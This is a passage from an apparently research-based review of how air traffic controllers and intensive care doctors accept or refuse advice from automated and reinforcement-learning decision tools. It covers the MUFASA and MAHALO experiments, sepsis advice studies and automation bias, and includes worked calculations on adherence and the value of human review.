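All three differences were statistically significant. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) reported the same pattern in an early account of the work, *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*.

The amount of traffic mattered as much as conformance. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. The difference between how much they agreed with their own solutions and with their colleagues' was also smaller in heavy traffic (0.33, compared with 0.61 in light traffic), though this may be due to chance (p = 0.095). Controllers may accept any workable solution when they are busy.

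In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's terms, the adherence θ fell from about 0.75 to 0.57 when the advice deviated from the controllers' own solutions. The size of this fall overstates the harm, because accepting a copy of one's own solution changes little. If a different solution were better, an acceptance rate of 57% would still deliver more than half of the possible gain, unless controllers mainly rejected the advisories that would have helped most.

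The simulation was simpler than real control because all the aircraft flew at one altitude, so controllers could only change headings and speeds. The traffic also moved at four times its normal speed.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers also rejected about a quarter of the advisories that repeated their own solutions. TU Delft's page about the follow-up project, *MUFASA 2*, lists 61 rejections out of 256 (23.8%), while the acceptance rate in Westin's thesis implies 64. Deviation from the controllers' recorded practice cannot explain any of these rejections.

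One possibility is that controllers don't solve the same conflict in the same way every time. In the follow-up project, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, gave 14 Swedish controllers the same disguised conflict four times. Nine of them were trainees. How consistent they looked depended on how the researchers described the solutions:

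- Seven controllers always sent the aircraft they moved first behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice.
- Only six always chose the same aircraft to move.
- Only three consistently chose both the same aircraft and a turn to the right.

A controller can therefore use a consistent strategy and still vary the details, so an advisory based on one recorded solution may follow that strategy but apply it to the wrong aircraft.

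A little inconsistency in a controller's own choices can produce a 25% rejection rate, even without any distrust of automation. Suppose a controller uses one solution 85% of the time and another 15% of the time, and rejects any advisory that differs from their current choice. A randomly chosen replay of their past solutions would match that choice in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases, so they would reject about a quarter of replays. Real controllers are probably less strict, since they accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions.

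The response times in the original experiment are consistent with this. Controllers took 7.2 seconds to reject a colleague's solution and 6.0 seconds to reject their own. Westin had expected them to reject a colleague's solution quickly, because they would see at once that it was unlike their own. He suspects that some of the replays were poor examples of how the controller usually worked, perhaps because the controller had since learned a better solution.

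Another possibility is that controllers distrust machines. In the follow-up, five experienced controllers were told that some advisories came from a human controller and others from automation. They rejected only one of 20, too few to compare rejection rates between the two sources. Some said they had accepted solutions they disagreed with, so acceptance in an experiment doesn't always mean agreement. On questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and 19% more similar to their own, although the solutions were identical. Because some data were lost, these comparisons included only four controllers. Westin and colleagues concluded that they had not established a bias against automated advice.

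A third explanation is that controllers reject advice when the display doesn't make the reasons clear. The experiment with the nine trainees tested this by comparing two versions of a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The trainees said that one version made the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand, but they accepted advisories equally often with both. They accepted 77.8% of the conformal advisories and 66.7% of the others, a difference of two advisories out of 18, which is far too small to be reliable. Of the three explanations, inconsistency has the best support.

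### Comparing personal, group and learned advice

The advice in MUFASA always came from people. MAHALO, the later European project, added advice from a program that had learned to optimise. Westin, Borst and colleagues report MAHALO's two experiments, with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. After excluding faulty data, they analysed the results of 18 Italians and 14 Swedes.

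Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, which were six different scenarios repeated six times each. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advisory:

- Personal advisories followed the controller's own pattern of solutions.
- Group advisories came from a neural network trained on the solutions of all the controllers. It looked at an image of the conflict and chose an aircraft and a turn, in steps of about five degrees.
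- Optimised advisories came from reinforcement learning and made no use of the controllers' solutions.

The third kind combined Q-learning, which estimates the values Q(s,a) described in the first section, with an existing geometric method called modified voltage potential. The geometric method treats aircraft rather like electric charges. Other aircraft repel the one being steered, its destination attracts it, and the combination gives a heading. The Q-learning program adjusted only two of the method's settings, the target distance between aircraft and how far ahead it looked before ordering a turn. The goals were to avoid losses of separation and keep aircraft close to their planned routes. This limited how strange the advice could be, because every recommendation was still a turn that the geometric method could produce.

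A few weeks later, the controllers supervised a program that did the routine work and gave advisories about two of the six conflicts. They saw each conflict nine times, once for each combination of the three kinds of advisory and three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, the display showed a line for the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest level added text that described the solution and stated the planned separation.

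Controllers could accept an advisory as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Only the Swedish controllers could reject an advisory and deal with the other aircraft. They also rated how far they agreed with it and whether they would have solved the conflict the same way.

### A split result

The researchers gave the Q-learning program different options in the two countries, and it produced different advice. In Italy, the optimised advisories appeared 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a turn of about 15 degrees. In Sweden, they appeared after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for a much wider separation.

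The planned separation matters because a wider gap, or a later decision, needs a sharper turn. Suppose two equally fast aircraft are on a collision course, each d miles from the point where their paths cross, and one of them turns. The closest they will come to each other is

closest approach = 2 · d · sin(θ/2) · sin(δ/2)

where θ is the angle between their original courses and δ is the angle of the turn. One of the MAHALO conflicts had an angle of 68 degrees. With an invented distance of 45 miles, a 15-degree turn gives a separation of 6.6 miles. If the controller waits until the aircraft are 30 miles from the crossing and wants 10.5 miles between them, the turn has to be about 36 degrees. Someone used to small margins could reasonably find such a turn wasteful.

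The table gives the results for the conflict at 68 degrees (A) and another at 134 degrees (B). Distances are in nautical miles.

| | Separation planned by optimised advice | Agreement ratings | Usual response to optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 | Optimised rated highest | Accepted as given |
| Italy, B | 7.7 | No clear overall difference | No clear difference from the other kinds |
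| Sweden, A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised rated above group | Often nudged |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 | Optimised rated lowest | Often nudged or turned the other way |

Personal advisories, which were supposed to copy each controller's own solutions, did worse than optimised ones in the first Italian conflict. This suggests that deviation from a controller's recorded habits was not the main cause of refusal. The controllers also rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the personal advice was. After they accepted or altered an optimised advisory, the final separation differed from the proposed one by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for a personal advisory.

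The most likely reason is that the personal advisories were only weakly tailored to each controller. The researchers had planned to train a separate neural network for each controller, but they had too little data, so they built each model from patterns in the controller's recorded solutions. Each model relied on six solutions to the same conflict, and most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, direction or separation. The Italian result therefore shows that controllers responded well to advice that seemed familiar, even though a program had produced it without studying them. It doesn't show that they liked advice that deviated from their own practice.

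For each conflict, the researchers divided the controllers in half according to how close their usual separation distance was to the optimised one. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the controllers with closer preferences accepted the optimised advice more readily. At least half of them left its separation unchanged, while the median change in the other group was 2.57 miles. In the second Swedish conflict, both groups reduced the separation, by a median of 1.05 miles in the closer group and 3.24 miles in the other.

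This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of explanation allow 84 comparisons between the halves. Eleven reached the usual threshold of significance, and about four would be expected to do so by chance. In one of the 11, from the first Italian conflict, the controllers with more distant preferences agreed more with the advice. Separation also can't explain the first Swedish conflict, where controllers rated the optimised advice higher than the group advice even though the optimised advice had a planned gap of 10.7 miles. When controllers received group advice there, they often turned the aircraft in the opposite direction, so direction may have mattered more than distance.

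Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their Swedish results support this better than their Italian ones. The two experiments can't show whether Italian and Swedish controllers have different attitudes, because the optimised advice, the response options and the training data for the group advice all differed. With two conflicts and only 14 or 18 people in each experiment, a single awkward advisory could change the averages considerably.

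### More explanation did not bring more acceptance

The MAHALO researchers expected explanations to help most when the advice differed from what the controller would have done. The level of explanation had no significant overall effect, and the trend ran opposite to their expectation. In the second Italian conflict, agreement with group advisories rose as the explanation became fuller, but agreement with personal and optimised advisories fell.

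The researchers suggest that the fuller display helped controllers see the planned separation and compare it with their own preference. A controller who likes a gap of 7 miles may accept a heading without noticing that it will produce a gap of 10. Once the screen shows the figure, the controller reduces it. Controllers whose preferences were close to the optimised separation generally responded the same or better as the explanation increased, while the others usually responded worse. On this account, the explanation worked properly because it gave controllers a better basis for deciding, even though some of them decided against the advice.

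Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* that the most favourable combination in the project was highly personalised advice with little explanation. They remark that controllers didn't need reasons as long as the system was doing what the controllers considered right. They still recommend an explanation when the system disagrees with the controller, even though it may not increase acceptance, because the controller needs to judge whether the advice suits the situation.

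*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, also found that experts preferred plain advice. In the study, 21 experts and students judged solutions from a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best. One display showed only the proposed paths and instructions. A second coloured the safe and unsafe areas that the program had explored, and a third set out the steps of the solution in order, with alternatives. Experts rated the first display the most acceptable, and in interviews they all preferred it because it let them decide faster. Students found every display more acceptable than the experts did and trusted the solutions more.

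The experts were reluctant to accept a solution they had not created. They tended to assume their own was better until shown otherwise, whereas students treated the two as equals. One controller feared being unable to recover quickly if something went wrong after following someone else's plan. Deviation has this drawback even when the advice is good, because a controller has to keep handling the aircraft after accepting an advisory and may understand the situation less well when the plan is not their own.

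Some of the experts' objections concerned the solutions themselves. The algorithm tended to move few aircraft, while experienced controllers sometimes move several so that no single flight has most of the delay. The algorithm's objective did not include this kind of fairness. An expert who refuses such a solution is objecting to how it distributes delay rather than to its unfamiliarity, so a fuller explanation would not resolve the objection.

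The two findings about experience may be related, since people with settled habits have something to compare the advice with. But the students were also younger and still in training, and may have been less willing to criticise a tool that researchers had presented to them.

### Doctors and the AI Clinician

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, also observed how clinicians respond to advice from an actual reinforcement learning policy for sepsis. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records of 18,143 patients and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians, mostly senior physicians, at one American hospital system. The clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patient cases based on real records.

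The researchers chose moments when the policy's recommendation differed from what most clinicians in the records had done for similar patients. Each participant treated the first patient without advice. For the second, they saw a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw which measurements had most influenced how the program classified the patient. For the fourth, a chart compared five possible treatments by estimated value and showed how often clinicians had used each. The researchers randomized the order of the patients but kept the four conditions in this order.

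The measure was concordance, meaning agreement between the clinician's choice and the recommendation, whether or not the advice caused it. Participants decided whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged both the fluid and the vasopressor, and full concordance required agreement on both. Full concordance was about 42% with the advice and 33% without. Only 24 decisions were made without advice, and if all the decisions were independent, the margin of error on the nine-point difference would be about 22 points, so the true effect could be substantial or zero.

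Explanations changed participants' opinions, but concordance between their decisions and the advice stayed roughly the same. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful when they could see the influential measurements than when they saw only the text, and they said it did more for their confidence. They rated cases as harder when they saw the chart of alternatives than when they had no advice, perhaps because they had more to consider. Everyone saw the conditions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the tool could account for some of these changes in opinion.

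These cases are also a weaker test of deviation than they seem. The researchers selected them for a conflict with past practice, but in two of the four cases, most of the senior physicians who treated the patients without advice chose what the policy recommended. The study had no comparison set of recommendations chosen to match past practice, so it cannot show that these clinicians would have followed familiar advice more often.

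### Accepting part of the advice

The recorded comments are much more informative than the concordance rate. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the 24 clinicians into four groups by how they used the advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts of a recommendation and changed, delayed or rejected others |
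| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation completely or overrode it |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Across all the groups, clinicians made 72 decisions with the advice. It had no influence on 45 of them and partly influenced 15. In the other 12, clinicians changed their decision completely to match the advice. A concordance rate of 42% therefore overstates how often the advice persuaded clinicians, because they often agreed with it for their own reasons.

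Clinicians sometimes negotiated the choice of drug, the dose or the timing. One didn't exactly disagree with a recommendation for a vasopressor, but wanted to try fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluid didn't work. Another was glad to let the program set the exact amount of fluid once the clinician agreed with the general plan. Clinicians were more willing to follow unfamiliar advice for patients who seemed fairly stable, and one described the choice in such a case as a coin toss.

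This behaviour may be sensible for each decision and still lead to an untested treatment. Without advice, 63% of participants' decisions fully matched the senior physicians' majority choice. With advice, 50% did, and only six of the 36 decisions that departed from the majority fully matched the policy's recommendation. The advice seems to have moved some clinicians away from ordinary care and towards treatments that neither the majority nor the policy had chosen, though the drop from 63% to 50% was not statistically significant.

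Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's formula mixes only the recommended policy and usual practice, so it leaves out this third option. If a doctor delays a vasopressor by two hours and gives half the recommended fluid, the treatment follows neither policy, and its value may be higher or lower than both. A developer who records such a case as "accepted" or "rejected" will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

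### What the doctors wanted

Eight clinicians said they would expect the program to repeat treatment guidelines, which at the time generally called for fluid first and a vasopressor if blood pressure remained low. One participant objected to a vasopressor recommendation, saying that doctors never go straight to one. Another, who did not think the patient's blood pressure was low, said "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI".

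Five other clinicians, mostly among the more experienced, judged both the program and their colleagues by their own practice. One suggested that a developer could win people over by showing that the program agreed with them 95% of the time. Such a program would be easy to trust and could save time, but it could improve treatment only in the remaining 5% of cases.

The participants disagreed about the value of other doctors' practice. The chart of alternatives persuaded one clinician to give fluid instead of restarting a vasopressor, partly because it showed that very few colleagues would have restarted the drug. Another clinician distrusted what other people did and thought it a bad basis for practising medicine. Showing doctors what their colleagues do can therefore make one more likely to accept advice and another less likely.

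Many objections had little to do with deviation. Eleven clinicians wanted information that the program lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to a leg raise, which quickly tests whether fluid will help. Several found the doses odd. The policy's third level of fluid was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". This dose came from dividing past doses into equal groups, and the data included many periods in which patients received very little. Four hours also seemed too long to commit to a risky treatment without checking its effect.

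Some clinicians said that their trust would depend on published evidence, preferably a randomised trial. The program had no such evidence, and its developers could not supply it from past records, especially where the policy and the doctors disagreed, so refusing to follow the program was reasonable. Seniority made no obvious difference in this study. Both of the clinicians who always accepted part of the advice were senior physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored it.

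### How much of the refusal comes from deviation

MUFASA gives the only fairly clean estimate. Controllers refused 43.4% of their colleagues' solutions and 25% of their own, a difference of 18.4 percentage points. The reported statistical test implies an uncertainty of about 12 points either way. If deviation caused the whole difference, it accounts for about two in five refusals of a colleague's solution. The share could be higher, since some replays of a controller's own solutions no longer matched what that controller would have done. It could be lower, since controllers may have had practical reasons for preferring their own solutions.

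This estimate applies to small deviations. The alternatives were human solutions from colleagues, and everyone could see that they worked. None of these experiments compared how controllers respond to a safe but thoroughly unfamiliar plan with how they respond to an equally good familiar one. Acceptance might fall much more for the unfamiliar plan, and MUFASA provides no way to calculate by how much.

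Opacity explains less of operators' reluctance to accept advice than designers of explanations had hoped. In all four studies that tested clearer displays or fuller reasons, acceptance stayed more or less the same, and it was sometimes lower. But the explanations mostly described the recommendation or how the program had arrived at it, and offered little evidence that following it would give a better result than the operator's own plan. The chart of alternatives shown to doctors came closest to doing so, but its values were the same unproven estimates that critics of the AI Clinician dispute. An explanation backed by a successful trial might have a different effect.

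In intensive care, we don't know how much deviation from usual practice contributes to clinicians refusing advice. The sepsis advice was unusual in some cases, but it was also oddly dosed, based on incomplete information and unsupported by trials. The clinicians' remarks suggest that each of these problems led to some refusals. The study had 24 participants and no comparison set of advice that matched usual practice, so it can't show how many refusals each problem caused. Whether operators refuse the right recommendations is a separate question, which requires tests with deliberately unsafe advice.

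The evidence also weakens one argument for conservative policies, that people will accept familiar advice more readily. Such policies stay close to a group's average practice, but what is familiar differs from person to person. Every non-conformal advisory in MUFASA was something a trained controller had done, yet controllers still accepted these advisories less often. In MAHALO, advice based on the group's preferences received the lowest agreement ratings in one Swedish conflict, and Cocchioni and colleagues found no added benefit from it overall. A policy can therefore diverge only slightly from human practice and still give many doctors or controllers advice that seems foreign to them. Where practice varies as widely as it does in steroid use for septic shock, any single recommendation will contradict the habits of a large share of its recipients.

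## Does human review stop bad deviations and let good ones through?

When a doctor refuses a recommendation, the patient misses a benefit if the advice was good and avoids harm if it was bad. People who favour deviation tend to count refusals as lost benefits, while people who favour caution count them as harm prevented. Each side can be right about some refusals, so the value of human review depends on whether operators refuse harmful advice much more often than good advice. A group at Imperial College London, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, has studied this with intensive care doctors.

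### How far advice moves a prescription

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, using patient data on a computer. Each doctor completed 16 trials, the first four of them for practice. In the other 12, the doctor saw one of four displays:

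- the patient's data alone
- the data and a graph of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and the five measurements that contributed most to the program's classification of the patient.

Different doctors saw the same patient with different displays, so the researchers could compare the doses chosen with each display to those chosen by doctors who saw only the data.

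| Added information | Difference in fluid (ml/hour) | Difference in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences for AI advice were statistically significant, with or without an explanation, but those for other doctors' doses were not. The measure ignores direction, so even two groups of doctors with identical information would differ somewhat by chance. Other doctors' doses may have had less effect because they were shown as a graph of many doses, with no single number to copy.

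The explanation made no clear difference to the doses, and doctors who rated it as useful did not follow the advice more closely. Nagendran and colleagues also found no clear link between doctors' experience and how closely they followed the advice. The experiment shows that a recommendation can change a prescription, but not whether the change is an improvement, because nobody knows the right doses for these patients.

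### Safe and deliberately unsafe advice

To find out whether doctors can recognise bad advice, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, ran an experiment with 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care room. It had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, as follows:

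1. The doctor assessed the patient, chose doses for the next hour and said whether they wanted a second opinion, normally from a senior colleague.
2. A screen showed recommended doses and four kinds of explanation.
3. The doctor could change the doses or the answer about a second opinion.
4. The doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

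The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, to build some trust. The doctors believed the tool had performed well on past records but had not yet been tested on new patients.

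Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes cases where doctors let the advice through and asked for a second opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that whoever was asked would probably have rejected it. Comparing 92% with 29% makes the doctors look better at telling unsafe advice from safe advice than they were, because the 29% leaves out requests for a second opinion on safe advice. Doctors made such requests in 36% of safe cases, so they stopped or referred between 36% and 65% of safe recommendations, depending on how often they did both.

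Many of these requests had little to do with the advice, because doctors already wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, compared with 57% after they saw an unsafe one. Doctors with less than five years' experience asked more often than the others (70% against 28%), but each group stopped about four-fifths of the unsafe recommendations themselves.

Colleagues can also weaken the safeguard. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior doctors, had stopped the unsafe advice but then allowed it.

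Doctors can refuse advice and still be influenced by it. After unsafe advice they changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues also calculated

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Suppose a doctor plans a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and moves a tenth of the way towards it. The final dose is 0.15, half as much again as planned, although the doctor would certainly say that they had rejected the advice. The doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion, which may limit the damage.

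The eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) against 704 when it was safe. They paid little extra attention to the explanations, with 94 fixations per explanation against 75, which could be chance in so small a group. They didn't look back at the chart or monitor more often either. The doctors probably recognised the bad doses from the doses themselves. The explanations could hardly have helped, because the researchers showed the same ones for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe.

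### What a selective filter is worth

These rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations that deviate from practice, of which 900 are good and 100 harmful. If doctors accept 71% of the good ones and 17% of the harmful ones, patients receive 639 good deviations and 17 harmful ones. The advice helps on average as long as

639 × gain from a good deviation > 17 × cost of a harmful one

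A harmful deviation can therefore cost up to about 38 times what a good one gains. If doctors followed everything, the limit would be 900 ÷ 100 = 9. The limit depends heavily on how one counts requests for a second opinion:

| Response to the advice | Good deviations accepted | Harmful deviations accepted | Highest tolerable cost, in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors follow everything | 900 | 100 | 9 |
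| Doctors stop advice themselves | 639 | 17 | 38 |
| Referral also blocks harmful advice | 639 | 8 | 80 |
| Referral blocks harmful and good advice | 315 to 576 | 8 | 39 to 72 |

The figure of 80 is based on the assumption that senior colleagues reject every harmful recommendation referred to them and approve every good one. The figure of 38 does not depend on that assumption, but it is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe advice stopped is 75% to 91%, which puts the limit between 26 and 71. If 30% of deviations are harmful instead of 10%, the limit also drops, from 38 to about 10.

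Doctors also refuse good deviations. In this example, they block 83 harmful deviations and 261 good ones, so about three in four refusals deny the patient a benefit. Patients would do better if doctors followed every recommendation, unless a harmful deviation does more than 261 ÷ 83 = 3.1 times as much harm as a good one does good. That could easily be true in intensive care, where a bad dose can kill a patient and a better one may help only slightly. Review can therefore help patients overall even when most refusals are mistakes.

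Average adherence would not show any of this. These doctors accept about 66% of all recommendations. Doctors who refused a third of them at random would accept about the same share, but their limit would still be 9.

The calculation treats all good deviations as equally valuable, although doctors may refuse the most valuable ones more often. The 71% also comes from asking whether doctors would stop a machine. In ordinary decision support, advice has no effect unless the doctor acts on it, so the share of good advice that reaches patients may be lower.

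### Errors that are harder to see

The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and other doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. A real program's mistakes are often less obvious, so these cases could exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested doctors using mistakes made by a working model. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients' records estimated the model's value at 2.97 points above the clinicians'. Among patients who often had abnormal results in at least five of eight groups of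 measurements, the model's value was 2.98 points below the clinicians'. That deficit could be due to chance, but the drop relative to simpler cases was statistically significant. Harmful deviations may therefore be most common in the complex cases where doctors most want help.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, one of them without advice. Five specialists had rated every treatment option without seeing the model's output. Always following the model would have led to a top-rated treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Doctors chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of decisions without advice and 56.3% when they saw a single recommendation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Lists of treatments to consider or to avoid brought no clear improvement either.

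The doctors were not good at deciding when to accept a recommendation in full. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, versus 8.0% for unaided doctors, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. They were better at adapting recommendations, much like the clinicians in the earlier 24-person study who negotiated with the AI Clinician's advice. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor, versus 25.5% of unaided doctors. When it was good, they chose such treatments less often than unaided doctors.

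The adapted treatments were far more likely to be top-rated than treatments further from the poor advice. With only six cases, this may partly be luck, since the best treatment may have been next to the recommended one in some of them. Still, the calculation above does not count the benefit when bad advice leads a doctor to a better plan.

Participants accepted plausible errors more often in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses. They accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. If doctors accepted 50% of harmful deviations and still accepted 71% of good ones, the limit of 38 would fall to about 13.

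Doctors who accept a wrong suggestion would sometimes have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared doctors who saw a program's suggestions with doctors who didn't. When the suggestion was wrong, 57% of those who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis, but so did 40% of those who hadn't seen it. The difference was not statistically significant. Human review gives little protection against an error the doctor would also have made alone, but following the advice then leaves the patient no worse off than they would have been without it.

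### Good advice that looks wrong

In the simulation suite, "unsafe" meant a dose that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, so the experiment measured how well doctors recognise advice that other doctors would reject. A treatment that was better than current practice but looked reckless to most doctors would have counted as unsafe, and stopping it would have counted as a success. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that users will have to separate novel but superior advice from harmful advice. Their experiment could not test whether they can do this, because nobody knows the best doses in sepsis.

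Diagnosis is easier to test because researchers can check the answers. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025) examines how dermatologists responded when a program contradicted them. When the dermatologists were right and the program was wrong, they kept their own answer in 86% of cases, close to the 83% of unsafe advice that intensive care doctors stopped. But when the program was right and the dermatologists were wrong, they switched to the correct answer in only 10% of cases.

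These dermatologists therefore accepted 10% of the good deviations and gave up a correct answer in 14% of the cases with bad ones. At these rates, the limit in the earlier calculation would be about 6, lower than the 9 for following all the advice. A high rate of refusing bad advice does not prove good judgement, because a doctor who ignores the program also refuses all the bad advice.

Doctors diagnosing ear diseases were much more receptive. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), they accepted the program's answer in 395 of 499 disagreements, and the final diagnosis was correct in 96% of those cases. When they rejected its answer, the final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of 104 cases. Most rejections missed a chance to correct the diagnosis, but the program was right in most disagreements, so the study shows little about how these doctors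 would handle a program that was often wrong.

Acceptance of contrary advice evidently varies a great deal with the task, the program and the people, so the rates from 38 doctors shown extreme dose recommendations for sepsis may not apply to other kinds of advice.

### Experience and time pressure

Less experienced staff are usually more likely to follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

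| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) also found that wrong advice misled medical students most and doctors with at least 11 years' experience least.

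In the ear disease study, professors accepted 66% of contrary recommendations, compared with 80% for junior residents and 84% for senior residents. Professors were also right more often than junior residents when they refused, ending with the correct diagnosis in 11 of 26 refusals, compared with 8 of 48.

Experience can also make people less willing to accept good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of a disease of the gullet, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after the AI made a correct suggestion. In the otitis study, by contrast, the more experienced doctors were less likely to keep their own wrong answers.

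*Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions", so they may have trouble learning from results when to distrust a program. This should be even harder in sepsis, because a doctor sees what happened after the treatment given but can't see what would have happened with another.

The doctors in the simulation suite had no time pressure, unlike doctors on a busy ward. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with a program's estimates. Each time, they were under time pressure for half of the images. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain genetic test.

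The program improved accuracy overall. But in about 7% of all assisted estimates, an expert whose own estimate had been right without the program changed it to a wrong one after seeing the program's wrong one. The chance of being misled by wrong advice is higher than 7%, because the 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the program was right.

Time pressure made these reversals worse but not more frequent. The average error in such cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, according to *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment. The experts also moved further towards the program's estimate under time pressure, while those with more professional experience relied on it less.

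Controllers in MUFASA were also more willing to accept advice in heavy traffic, but the experiment included no unsafe advisories, so it didn't test whether busy controllers would accept more of them.

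## Can advice be designed so that useful deviations are followed?

When an operator may refuse advice, the best policy to carry out is not always the best policy to recommend. Suppose that 80% of a certain group of patients survive under usual practice. A small change in treatment would raise survival to 82%, and doctors would follow a recommendation to make it 80% of the time. A large change would raise survival to 85%, but doctors would follow that recommendation only 20% of the time. If doctors who refuse go back to usual practice, then for any action a

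gain from recommending a = adherence to a × (survival with a − survival under usual practice)

Recommending the small change lowers mortality by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 percentage points, and recommending the large one lowers it by 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Among 1,000 patients, that is 16 lives saved compared with 10, although the large change would save 50 if every doctor followed it. The large change becomes the better recommendation once doctors follow it more than 32% of the time, because 0.32 × 5 = 1.6.

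This calculation assumes that the patients for whom doctors accept the large change would gain an average amount from it. If doctors accept it mainly for patients who would gain more, say 10 points, recommending it would still gain an average of 2.0 points per patient at 20% adherence. Such selective acceptance is plausible, since the doctors in the simulated intensive care room refused unsafe advice far more often than safe advice.

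### Advice that works only if people keep following it

The basic model of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet uses the same adherence θ for every action. For a single isolated decision, θ then multiplies every gain equally, so the best recommendation is simply the best action. When one decision affects the next, this is no longer true. They give an example that could represent a newly introduced treatment:

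1. Under usual practice, the doctor gives a familiar treatment and the patient reaches a good state, worth +1 in every later period.
2. The policy recommends the new treatment, which brings a small extra reward of 0.1. If the doctor also follows the next recommendation, the patient reaches the same good state.
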